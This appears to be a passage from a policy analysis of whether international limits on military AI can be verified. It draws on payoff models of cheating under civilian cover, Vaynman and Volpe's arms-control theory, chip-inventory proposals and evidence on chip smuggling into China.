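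Suppose an inspector visits a laboratory in a given period with probability p, and a visit finds any banned work there with probability d. With the same numbers as before, cheating stops being worthwhile once p × d reaches 0.30. If d is 0.60, visiting in half of all periods, chosen at random, is enough to deter cheating. If civilian cover lowers d to 0.25, the chance of detection is only 0.25 even when a visit is certain, so no schedule with one visit per period can deter cheating. The other parties would have to make each visit more likely to find banned work, visit more than once per period, or raise the penalty from 140 to at least 180.

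Cover can also make the evidence from a visit misleading. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, which is used to judge whether data fit an innocent explanation. Medical researchers can usually assume that nobody is trying to deceive them, but an inspector has to expect that a laboratory has hidden evidence before the visit.

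### Cheating out of fear

A government may also cheat because it thinks its rival is cheating. To include this, let b be the probability it assigns to the rival having a hidden programme, and H the harm from facing that programme without a comparable one. If the government's own hidden programme would avert the harm, the net gain from cheating becomes (1 − P)(G + bH) − PL.

If G stays at 60 and L at 140, with P = 0.35 and H = 100, a state that fully trusts its rival (b = 0) would lose 10 by cheating, so it complies. Each percentage point of suspicion adds 0.65 to the payoff from cheating. Once the state thinks the chance that its rival is cheating is above about 15% (b = 0.15), it cheats, even though its ambitions have not changed.

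Two such states could end up in either of two stable situations. In the first, each is confident that the other complies, and neither gains by cheating. In the second, each is certain that the other cheats, and each does better by 55 if it cheats too than if it complies. Jervis illustrates this kind of problem with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who suspects that another will run off after a rabbit does better to chase a rabbit himself. Jervis sees fear of exploitation as the strongest driver of the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe.

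Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author ranked the outcomes if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did. He found that the worst would be for Russia to build alone, so he recommended building. Jervis points out that the author never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

Civilian cover makes this fear worse because it is available to everyone. A government that knows how easily it could hide a programme in its own companies will assume its rival could do the same, so b rises even if both are complying. Better detection makes the state less likely to cheat out of suspicion. At P = 0.40, it would still comply if it saw a one-in-three chance that its rival was cheating. Above about 0.53, it would not cheat even if it were certain that its rival was, though it would presumably leave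 the agreement openly instead. As P falls towards 0.30, the level of suspicion it can tolerate falls to zero.

H depends on how well a state could cope if its rival got ahead. Jervis argues that states able to survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before they respond. Opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the American lead was big enough to wait, while supporters thought it would almost certainly be catastrophic if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. In the model, lowering H from 100 to 40 raises the tolerable level of suspicion from 0.15 to about 0.38. Better defences against AI-guided weapons could therefore help an agreement survive, even if they didn't make cheating easier to detect.

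Civilian cover also reduces the warning that other states get of a rival's build-up. Jervis says that peaceful states can keep fewer arms if a rival would need a long time to acquire offensive weapons and could not disguise the purchase. He thought both conditions almost always held, but civilian cover undermines them. He was writing about telling attack from defence, not military work from civilian work, but AI makes that distinction difficult too. Software that recognises vehicles helps an army attack or defend, so outsiders would struggle to infer a state's intentions from it even if nobody hid it.

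Fear can also keep states from signing an agreement in the first place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their AI development if they can't trust others to do the same, because a state that held back alone could end up at a strategic disadvantage. Some governments that would have cheated out of fear will therefore never sign.

### The trouble with a secret weapon

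In the model so far, the cheat gets the full value of its weapon as long as nobody finds out. But a rival can't be deterred by a weapon it doesn't know exists. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) takes its title from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy the world if anyone attacks, but hasn't told anyone about it when the attack comes.

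Their argument concerns capabilities that may stop working once an enemy learns of them. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept quiet about it. Then a spy ring told the Soviets, who took countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to recover part of that ability. Secrecy had preserved a military advantage, but it had also kept the United States from using that advantage to influence Soviet behaviour in peacetime.

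Green and Long suggest that a government should conceal a capability that is irreplaceable and that the enemy could easily counter, and can more readily reveal one that is easy to replace and that the enemy would be slow to counter. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states are in fact more likely to signal a secret capability under roughly the second set of conditions. Military AI could fit either case. An enemy that learned how a model recognises launchers might defeat it with different camouflage nets, which favours secrecy. But if the army could retrain the model in a few weeks, it would lose little by revealing it.

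A state that has broken an agreement also can't reveal the weapon without revealing the breach. Suppose 20 of the 60 points in G come from deterring rivals and impressing allies, which the state can't do while it hides the weapon. G then falls to 40, and the gain of 16 under civilian cover almost disappears.

A state might get round this by showing what a weapon can do while hiding the technical details. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft worked while apparently feeding them false information about how. A CIA assessment in 1988 found no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long in *Article Review 145*, recommends this approach more generally. Whether a cheat could use it depends on what the agreement limits. A demonstration would reveal a breach of limits on capabilities, but if the agreement limits compute,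 a state could show off a very good targeting system without revealing how many chips it had used.

A weapon that doesn't exist may also deter a rival. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one that may have acquired advanced weapons. Some leaders of the big power would never attack, some always would, and opportunists attack if they believe the small power is unarmed. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power is exposed to the opportunists, so it has a strong reason to arm. If it can refuse inspections, the opportunists may hold back because they aren't sure, and the small power can avoid the cost of the weapons. Baliga and Sjöström cite reports that Saddam Hussein refused to dispel doubts about weapons he no longer had, for fear of encouraging his enemies.

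Civilian cover would create this kind of doubt automatically, since any state with a large AI industry might be hiding a military programme in it. Such a state may get some deterrence without cheating, so an actual hidden programme would add less, which weakens the incentive to cheat. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, doubt also leads some opportunists to attack a small power that they would have left alone had they known it was armed. And when two rivals have both signed an agreement, the same doubt can push each of them into cheating because it suspects the other.

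Their result also depends on the cost of the weapons. If arming is very expensive, the small power won't do it anyway, and if it is very cheap, the small power will probably arm whether or not there are inspections. Doubt reduces arming only when the cost is between these extremes. Since civilian cover makes military AI cheaper to develop, it may bring the cost closer to the level at which doubt no longer deters states. The model also fits some cases badly because it assumes one strong country, one weak one, and inspectors who never make mistakes. The United States and China are much closer to equals, and no inspector of AI would be that reliable.

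### Staff who talk and work that drags

A civilian laboratory employs people who did not sign up for secret military work. Some of them may disclose it, as Google's staff did with Project Maven.

Even a small risk of a leak from each person adds up. Suppose 50 people at the crop-survey company know what the project is for, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling someone who passes it on to a foreign government. This adds about 5 percentage points to the yearly chance of detection. Over three years, P rises from 0.22 to 0.33, which turns a gain of 16 into a loss of about 6. The true risk could be much lower in a country that imprisons leakers, or higher because people talk to each other and one resignation can prompt several more.

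The government's natural response is to tell fewer people. That works for some jobs, such as labelling images, but it is harder with engineers who have to find out why a model keeps missing launchers in snow. Green and Long report that in American programmes known only to a short list of people, secrecy limits even classified war games. Many players can't learn what a secret weapon does and have to take its performance on trust, which one organiser called "magic pixie dust". Commanders who know so little about a weapon are poorly prepared to plan how to use it. Holmes adds that a weapon nobody has practised with under realistic conditions may underperform or fail.

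Neither source measures how much secrecy delays development, and both are mainly about using a weapon well. But an engineer who can't ask colleagues for help, or test on real launchers without attracting attention, will probably take longer. In the model, delay lowers the payoff from cheating because each extra year gives the other parties another chance to detect it. At q = 0.08, cheating stops being worthwhile after about four years and three months. A project that takes five years instead of three has an expected loss of about 8. If the finished tool is also less reliable, G falls too.

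Cover can therefore both reduce and increase T. It lets a state prepare lawfully and convert quickly, but secrecy may slow the conversion. Which effect is larger probably depends on how closely the military task resembles the civilian one. A company that already counts lorries in satellite images could convert quickly with only a few people knowing. A university group that has to learn about jamming radars would need outside experts, new data and much more time.

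### What the simple model leaves out

The model assumes that q is the same every year. For AI, q would more likely rise towards the end, when the signs of conversion appear. Late detection still counts as detection in the formula, but it leaves the other parties less time to respond, so they may be able to do less about it.

It also assumes that a state faces no penalty if it is discovered after the programme has succeeded. A state exposed five years later may still face sanctions or find that nobody will sign the next agreement with it. A late penalty of 20, if certain, would cancel nearly all of the gain under civilian cover. Jervis suggests a related remedy, dividing one large bargain into a series of small ones. Each side can then see whether the other has kept its word before going further, and neither can gain much from a single betrayal.

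A government also doesn't decide as a single actor. A defence ministry may collect most of the gain from cheating while the foreign and finance ministries bear most of the loss, so it might cheat without telling the government's leaders. Officials could also be badly wrong about q, since a state rarely knows how much foreign intelligence agencies have seen. A government that believes its cover is good will cheat even if the cover is poor, and one that overestimates its rival's spies will comply even when it could have cheated undetected.

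Most importantly, the model treats the gain and the chance of detection as separate numbers, but both depend on the size of the programme. A hidden project with more people and chips should produce a better weapon, but it is also easier to find. If halving the programme halved both G and q, cheating under cover would gain a state about 10 instead of 16, and might still be worth doing. But the gain may not shrink in proportion. An army might get most of what it wants from a small fine-tuned model, and so lose little by keeping the programme tiny. Or it might need a model so large that a smaller effort would be worth almost nothing.

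## The view that civilian cover defeats limits on military AI

If states have an incentive to cheat under civilian cover because they probably won't be caught, the obvious remedy is closer inspection. The most detailed case against limits on military AI is that no state would let a rival inspect it that closely. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that inspectors able to recognise a breach involving AI would also learn a great deal about a country's other weapons and its industry.

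They don't think civilian cover defeats an agreement by itself. They point out that every modern arms control deal limits something with at least some civilian use. Governments agreed to limit nuclear weapons, for example, even though a civilian reactor programme can hide much of the work on a bomb. They argue that an agreement becomes nearly impossible only when a technology is in use almost everywhere and outsiders also can't easily tell its military version from its civilian one.

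### What makes a technology hard to limit

Vaynman and Volpe score a technology's distinguishability as low or high based on four attributes. One is its physical characteristics. Warships have large guns and heavy armour that cargo ships lack, but some lethal agents that also have peaceful uses are too small to see. Another is the development pathway. If the military and civilian versions need the same equipment and methods, a state can get most of the way to a weapon while appearing to do civilian work.

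They also look at deployment patterns (where and how people use the technology) and conversion speed (how quickly a state can turn the civilian version into a military one). A slow conversion gives other states more time to notice it. They weigh the attributes case by case when these support different conclusions. Disguise can also make a weapon less effective. A navy could once make a metal warship look like a merchant vessel, but the necessary changes made it a worse warship.

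The two attributes of integration are the range of a technology's uses and its marginal cost, which is the cost of making or using one more unit. Cheap technologies with many uses spread widely, so inspectors checking one use also see others. Suppose a treaty bans armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian drone factory to check that it isn't making them. They might also see how the company builds its power systems, which a competitor would like to know, and how many drones the country could produce in a war, which would help an enemy choose targets to bomb. Nuclear inspections carry less of this risk because they reveal very little about, for example, a country's tanks.

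A technology can have many military uses and few civilian ones, or the reverse, so they score military and civilian integration separately. For example, armies use artillery for many purposes, but civilians use it mainly to set off avalanches. In the payoff model, low distinguishability reduces the yearly chance of detection, and high integration limits how far inspections can raise it again.

The predictions below assume that everything else is equal, including how much the states want an agreement. "Niche" means low integration.

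| Technology | Prediction | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | Best prospects, because states need little extra monitoring and inspections reveal little | 2 | Agreements in both |
| Distinguishable and integrated | Modest prospects; states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors see | 16 | Agreements in all 16, though victors imposed three of them on defeated powers |
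| Indistinguishable and niche | Modest prospects; states accept intrusive inspections of a narrow set of activities | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early firearms, early long-range rockets or hypersonic vehicles |
| Indistinguishable and integrated (the "dead zone") | Worst prospects, because states need intrusive inspections but can't accept them | 5 | No agreements on cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles or later space technology; one on biological weapons, without verification |

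### The 29 episodes

To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapons platform in the modern era. They checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and against histories of failed talks. This gave them 24 technologies, five of which had changed so much over time that they counted each as two episodes. They wrote a case study of each of the 29 episodes.

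By their own scoring, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. This record is impressive, but the same two people scored both the technologies and the outcomes. The dead zone also has only five episodes, so one or two debatable scores make a difference there.

They count the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support. Yet they treat the lack of agreements on early firearms and hypersonic vehicles as neutral, because other factors made those limits unattractive. Few governments are likely to have wanted limits on lorries, so motor vehicles probably belong with the neutral cases.

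Biotechnology is harder to place. For the period since 1953, Vaynman and Volpe give it the same scores as chemical technology: low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration. But they put biotechnology in the dead zone, where the unverified Biological Weapons Convention fits the prediction fairly well. They put chemical technology among the niche cases, where the intrusive inspections of the Chemical Weapons Convention fit even better. Putting both in the dead zone would place a treaty with intrusive inspections there, while if both were niche cases, it would be hard to explain under the theory why states did not accept inspections for biological weapons too.

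This leaves three clear failures in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. The space case is the most useful because the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over rockets in the same years, with very different results.

### Rockets and satellites

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on long-range missiles. American satellites could already see the main Soviet launch sites, but according to a 1962 US intelligence estimate, the Soviet space programme and the Soviet military used the same boosters and launch facilities. A rocket on a pad might carry a satellite or a warhead. The Americans therefore asked to inspect both military and civilian sites, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed.

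By the early 1970s the military and civilian rockets looked different. Both countries had put missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack. Their space programmes had built larger, liquid-fuelled rockets to lift heavier loads, and launched them from well-known sites above ground. American analysts could now tell the two apart, so Washington stopped asking for inspections, and the two SALT agreements of the 1970s limited long-range missiles without requiring any.

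The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had also given both governments reason to manage nuclear risks, their arsenals had become more equal, and spy satellites had improved. Vaynman and Volpe accept that these changes helped, but they point to a 1971 US estimate that traced the new clarity to the rockets' design and launch sites. That estimate is good evidence about why Washington dropped its demand, although nobody could have relied on the difference between a silo and a launch pad without satellites to see it.

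Military and civilian uses of space technology, by contrast, became harder to tell apart. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and US analysts could usually identify them. According to a 1966 American report, a programme to put bombs in orbit would be "extremely difficult to conceal". The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned such weapons without any system for inspecting satellites. By the late 1970s, however, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Armed forces by then depended on satellites for navigation and targeting, and by the 1980s shipping companies and surveyors were using commercial ones.

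The superpowers tried and failed to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first talks, the Soviets repeatedly asked to add the US Space Shuttle to the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was civilian but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check. They also feared that the Soviets would hide weapons on ordinary satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. It added that inspections might pose an "unacceptable risk" of disclosing information. In the late 1980s, American officials still thought a ban would need on-site inspections, which they would not accept.

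Comparisons with other arms talks suggest that the technology mattered, and that politics alone doesn't explain why the satellite talks failed. Relations worsened sharply after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but the first satellite talks had stalled before then, and the same governments had signed the second SALT agreement that June. In 1987 they agreed on detailed inspections for shorter-range missiles, while the satellite talks went nowhere. Official statements are weaker evidence, because a government that wants to keep a weapon has good reason to call a ban unverifiable.

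The failed talks did not lead to unrestrained deployment. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites anti-satellite weapons as a case in which the superpowers held back through a tacit understanding. The dead zone may therefore rule out a verified treaty but still leave room for some restraint.

### The verdict on AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to have the same two problems as satellites. The signs of a system's purpose would be hidden in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. AI would also be built into so many weapons and products that even limited access to one system could reveal something about others. They conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", even after states understand its uses better.

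They repeated this verdict in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection about AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The chapter rejects proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check civilian nuclear sites. Those inspectors see little beyond a country's nuclear industry, but someone checking a large AI model might need its algorithms, its training data and details of how its owner uses it. The chapter also warns that AI could make other weapons harder to distinguish from civilian equipment. A warship without a crew needs no cabins or life support, so a navy might put missile launchers on what looks like an ordinary cargo ship.

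The cases of Project Maven, ChatBIT and the PLA's suppliers mostly support a low score for distinguishability, meaning how easily military AI can be told apart from civilian AI. However, military labels and field tests differ from civilian ones.

However, none of the 29 episodes is about a technology quite like AI. Vaynman and Volpe included only technologies that are weapons or platforms in their own right. They left out communications, manufacturing methods, components such as microprocessors, and technologies that improve other weapons, such as electricity and stealth. AI would be excluded too, because they describe it as a technology that enables many others. Their conclusion about AI is therefore extrapolated from technologies like drones and satellites.

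They had a sound reason to exclude these technologies. Most are hard to distinguish and in use everywhere, and no agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look stronger than it is. States never had much to gain from limiting electricity, but they might have a lot to gain from limiting AI in some weapons, so the absence of a treaty on electricity is no evidence that they couldn't agree on such limits.

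An agreement could also limit a particular weapon that uses AI, and the score for AI as a whole would then matter less. Lamberth and Scharre compare the present with the decades around 1900, when governments regulated submarines, aircraft and poison gas without trying to restrict engines or chemistry. Some of those rules failed badly in war. The submarine rules failed even though governments could define a submarine, because they required it to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, and even a lightly armed merchant ship could threaten a surfaced submarine.

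Narrowing what a treaty covers creates a problem that distinguishability scores don't capture, though. Vaynman and Volpe measure how easily outsiders can tell a military item from a civilian one. Cruise missiles score high because they look like nothing in civilian life. But if a treaty banned only the cruise missiles that choose their own targets, the difference between banned and permitted missiles would be in their software, as it would under a narrow rule on drones, so the high score would be misleading.

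### Could military AI come to look different?

Rockets show that the military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart. Of the five technologies that Vaynman and Volpe split into two periods, rockets and firearms became easier to distinguish, drones and satellites became harder, and biotechnology stayed hard. No technology that entered the dead zone had left it by 2020, when their data end. Rockets were never in it, because they were expensive and had few uses even when they all looked alike, so AI would have to change more than rockets did.

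In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, the two political scientists are more hopeful about this than they were in 2023. They point out that silos and larger space rockets resulted from choices governments made for other reasons, and that governments could make similar choices about AI. Armed forces could run military AI on separate networks and hardware, or add a technical "watermark" that civilian models lack. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to set and enforce such standards. Companies might join to charge governments higher prices, to keep access to valuable markets, or to get state help with the cost of complying.

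A watermark would do more to reassure others about honest states than to catch dishonest ones, because a government hiding a banned programme inside a crop-survey company would leave the watermark out. Silos were a more reliable sign of military use because armed forces wanted them to protect their missiles. A missile left on an open pad to pass for a space rocket would have been easier to destroy.

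A sign of military use is most informative when a state can't remove it without making the weapon worse. For AI, the signs that come closest to this are probably secure networks and trials on real military equipment. Both tend to appear late in a project, so they are more useful for checking limits on deployed systems than limits on research.

Chips with built-in checks might also help. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that such chips could block training on certain risky biological data. More speculatively, a chip might detect that it was running a military drone and lock itself. Recognising a known type of data seems much easier than recognising a military purpose. The paper adds that states may not need such checks on civilian chips if they trust their intelligence agencies to find every important military site, but that some dangerous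 uses of AI may not need an easily found site.

### What states might do instead

People who doubt that states can verify a general limit on AI draw very different conclusions. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject AI arms control altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, published the paper in July 2026, before the United States and China announced their dialogue on AI. They note that the same model can write a legal brief, draft a phishing campaign and help design proteins in a single day, with "no inspectable change in inventory".

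They expect China to sign an agreement and break it, while American law would hold US companies to its terms. They also think China wants limits because it is behind in the best models and chips and would gain from slowing the leader down. They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing, software and skilled workers. They cite estimates that the West's control over these inputs has a half-life of five to ten years.

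Dodge and Hochberg disclose that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote the part of their article that contains the verification argument, and that they edited it. The argument should be judged on its evidence regardless of who wrote it, but that evidence is thin. It is mostly examples of what AI can do, with no analysis of how any particular inspection method would fail.

They also say that other countries knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles but lacked the political will to enforce it. In the payoff model, this means the chance of detection was high and the penalty was close to zero. Better inspections would not have helped, and civilian cover was not the main problem.

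Efforts to deny technology to a rival also face a detection problem. Dodge and Hochberg report that Singapore charged three men in February 2025 with misrepresenting the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. A Reuters review of tender documents also found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments can't track chips well enough to verify a treaty, they will also have trouble keeping the chips out of China.

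Leaks can do less damage to a policy of denial than to a treaty, however. Lamberth and Scharre point out that training the most advanced models takes a great many chips, so even a leaky embargo hinders a buyer. A country that denies chips to its rival also leaves its own forces unrestricted, so it loses less if the policy fails. But a chip embargo does little to stop an army from downloading a small model for free and fine-tuning it, and it would not limit American military AI.

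Lamberth and Scharre, who also wrote the 2022 CNAS report, still see room for limits on particular uses. They think states are most likely to accept a limit when a weapon has modest military value and seems especially cruel, indiscriminate or destabilising. They suggest making such a limit verifiable by basing it on something outsiders can see. For example, if governments feared swarms of small drones that attack people, they could ban all small armed drones, with or without AI. Several Cold War treaties similarly limited whole classes of missile instead of only the nuclear-armed ones.

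This would make software inspections unnecessary, but armies would have to give up weapons that nobody objects to. It would not remove civilian cover either, because commercial drones would remain legal. In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, fighters quickly turned commercially available drones into weapons, according to the chapter in Kreps and colleagues.

Vaynman and Volpe suggested in 2023 that states limit conduct instead of capabilities. Each state would watch what its rivals' forces do, without needing to know what their companies and laboratories were developing. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of rules for how uncrewed naval vessels behave near other ships, including how they signal before using force. Another navy could see a breach, whatever algorithm was on board. Civilian cover would give a cheat little advantage, because developing the vessel in secret would not break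 the rule.

States would keep to limits on conduct largely out of fear of retaliation. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. This fear can keep both sides compliant without inspectors, but it also means that an accident can end the restraint. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in retaliation, and Hitler responded with the Blitz. A malfunctioning drone could start a similar exchange. Many limits on conduct would also allow a weapon in some circumstances, so they would lack the simplicity that helps complete bans last.

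The main drawback of limiting conduct, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, is that states can respond to a breach only after the damage is done. They think this may be tolerable, but that surely depends on the damage. If an uncrewed ship comes too close to a frigate, the frigate's government can protest and the rule may survive. But if software orders a nuclear launch in breach of a rule, other states may find out only once the missiles are in the air. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably couldn't observe what part AI plays in nuclear command. The Trump–Xi understanding on military decisions also limits conduct and has the same weakness.

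Because such limits do not restrict development, a government could also obey them for years and then break them on the first day of a war, using a fully tested system it had built lawfully. Its rivals would know this and probably keep building similar systems.

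## The view that a hidden programme would be too small to pay

Vaynman and Volpe doubt that inspectors could recognise military AI without seeing too much else. Other writers start with how much work a state could hide. The most capable AI models need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and researchers with rare skills. If the other parties to an agreement can account for almost all of these, a state that cheats has little left to work with, and the result may not be worth the risk.

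In the payoff model, this view means that G, the gain from a hidden programme that succeeds, is small. With the earlier figures for civilian cover, cheating is no longer worthwhile once G falls from 60 to about 40. But a smaller programme is also harder to find, and halving the yearly chance of detection to 0.04 would lower the break-even gain to about 18.

### Chips, power and people

Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 graphics chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2030, a single frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) could need millions. That many chips would fill data centres the size of small cities and use the output of whole power stations, both of which satellites can see.

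The supply of chips is also easy to watch. A few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design the chips for advanced AI, and a few factories in Taiwan, the United States and China make them. Governments could trace most existing chips through these companies' sales records and send auditors to the factories to track new ones.

Skilled people are scarce too. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. If fifty of them stopped publishing and moved to the same provincial city, their former colleagues would probably notice.

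A hidden project would also fall further behind declared companies each year. They could keep buying chips, while the hidden project would have to rely on the chips it had already set aside or risk discovery by getting more.

### Plan A and its numbers

The most detailed version of this argument is *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. Subtitled "Plan A", it is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down existing ones, and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other country's auditors can inspect. This delays superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

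Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text, reports in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that the plan's authors think the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. He then supposes that China hides the other 1.5 per cent and uses it to train the most dangerous military AI it can. The authors calculate that this project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

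The scenario itself gives a hidden project about 500,000 H100-equivalents, only 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. That figure is an assumption for one branch of the story. A supplement on covert projects estimates that China, starting a year before the deal, could divert 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a breach. Alexander's 1.5 per cent seems to be the top of that range, rounded up.

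| Figure | What it refers to | Against 200 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 per cent | Existing chips that the two governments fail to trace, in Alexander's summary | 3 million |
| 0.1 to 1.4 per cent | Compute that China could divert before the deal without clear evidence of a breach (80 per cent range) | 200,000 to 2.8 million |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | The authors' median estimate for a hidden project, before allowing for later detection | 0.75 per cent |
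| 500,000 H100-equivalents | The hidden project in one branch of the scenario | 0.25 per cent |

Alexander also writes that the United States could be confident of finding 98.5 per cent of China's own chips, but the supplement's range is a share of the world's chips. Figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) imply that China held about 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If that share stayed the same, 1.4 per cent of the world's compute would be about 15 per cent of China's.

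Half a million chips is also a lot in absolute terms. It is twenty times the number that trained GPT-4, and not far short of what xAI, a leading American developer, had at the end of 2025. Plan A argues that it is too few to build an AI that improves itself until its owner can overpower every rival. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents go to AI research, so open researchers would have roughly 200 times as much compute as hidden ones. But a defence ministry that only wanted better targeting software for a few years could do a great deal with 500,000 chips.

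### Objections to the plan

In the online discussion that the AI Futures Project opened, one commenter argued that someone could discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, so a hidden project could read about such a method. Others pointed out that the plan also has regulators slow this kind of research, and that having to publish makes it less profitable. One member of the project has since accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

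Another commenter worried that if a hidden project built a smarter AI than anyone else had, its government might seize a few per cent of the declared data centres and run the new system there. One per cent of the 200 million declared chips is 2 million, four times the size of the hidden project, so the project could quickly become much larger. He would prefer to dismantle the factories that make advanced chips. Kokotajlo replied that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would then give its owner more of an advantage, because nobody else would have many. Both points seem right. A large declared stock makes a hidden project small by comparison, but it also gives a cheating government more chips to seize.

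The plan also requires a lot of the states that join it, because the hidden share is small only if they open nearly everything else to foreign inspection. This brings back the disclosure problem. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, objects that monitors would have physical access to almost all AI activity at a time when businesses and politicians relied on AI for most of their decisions. It adds that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes between the two governments before they start destroying each other's chips. Kokotajlo answered that even a loosely structured deal would be better than none.

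### What chip smuggling shows

No international inventory of AI chips exists, so nobody has tried to hide chips from one. The nearest evidence comes from chips smuggled into China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that they amounted to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is about a third of China's AI compute and 3 per cent of the world's, twice the share that Alexander supposes a cheat could hide.

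Epoch AI reached this figure by estimating the same total in two ways. One estimate starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. The researchers added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Nearly nine-tenths of these came from two cases, one involving servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other involving chips apparently missing from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. The researchers reduced the total to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

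The other estimate starts with the market inside China. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. After adding an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers, they got a median of about 700,000 chips. They combined the estimates by running many simulations that drew each uncertain number at random, and they gave more weight to the diversion cases.

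The weakest part is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch AI's central guess is a quarter, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it considers rates from 10 to 80 per cent. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk are similar, but this is only weak confirmation because Epoch AI borrowed part of CNAS's method and ChinaTalk started from CNAS's number.

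Evading export controls is easier in some ways than evading an inventory. A smuggler has to get a chip out of the legal supply chain and into China, where selling it is legal, so dealers can advertise it and the buyer can run it in an ordinary data centre. A chip left out of an agreed inventory would have to stay hidden for years from inspectors entitled to ask about it, while it used electricity and more and more staff knew where it was.

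An inventory would also give investigators a number to check. According to press reports, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Counting can reveal a gap like this one, of about 50,000 chips, but not where the chips went. CNAS (2025) suggests that the United States require chip owners abroad to prove periodically that their chips are not in China, which would reveal losses sooner.

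In other ways an inventory would be easier to evade. A government that wanted to cheat could control the customs officers, the police and the inspectors' travel permits. It might also already have hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips whose paper trail ends at a shell company abroad, and it could leave these off its declaration without diverting any new ones.

But those chips would soon be a small share of the world's total. If all the chips in Epoch AI's median estimate were still working in 2029, they would be about a third of 1 per cent of the 200 million in Plan A. Many might not last that long, since one of the plan's critics thinks most such chips fail after about five years of use. The smuggling evidence makes Plan A's hidden project of 500,000 chips look quite achievable, but it also supports the plan's claim that such a project would be tiny beside the declared stock.

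### Cheap ideas and expensive models

A hidden project might make up for its lack of chips with better methods. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 innovations used in the first and most compute-intensive stage of training two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. He worked out how much computing and what hardware the original experiments used. A cap of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, on one machine with eight much older chips.

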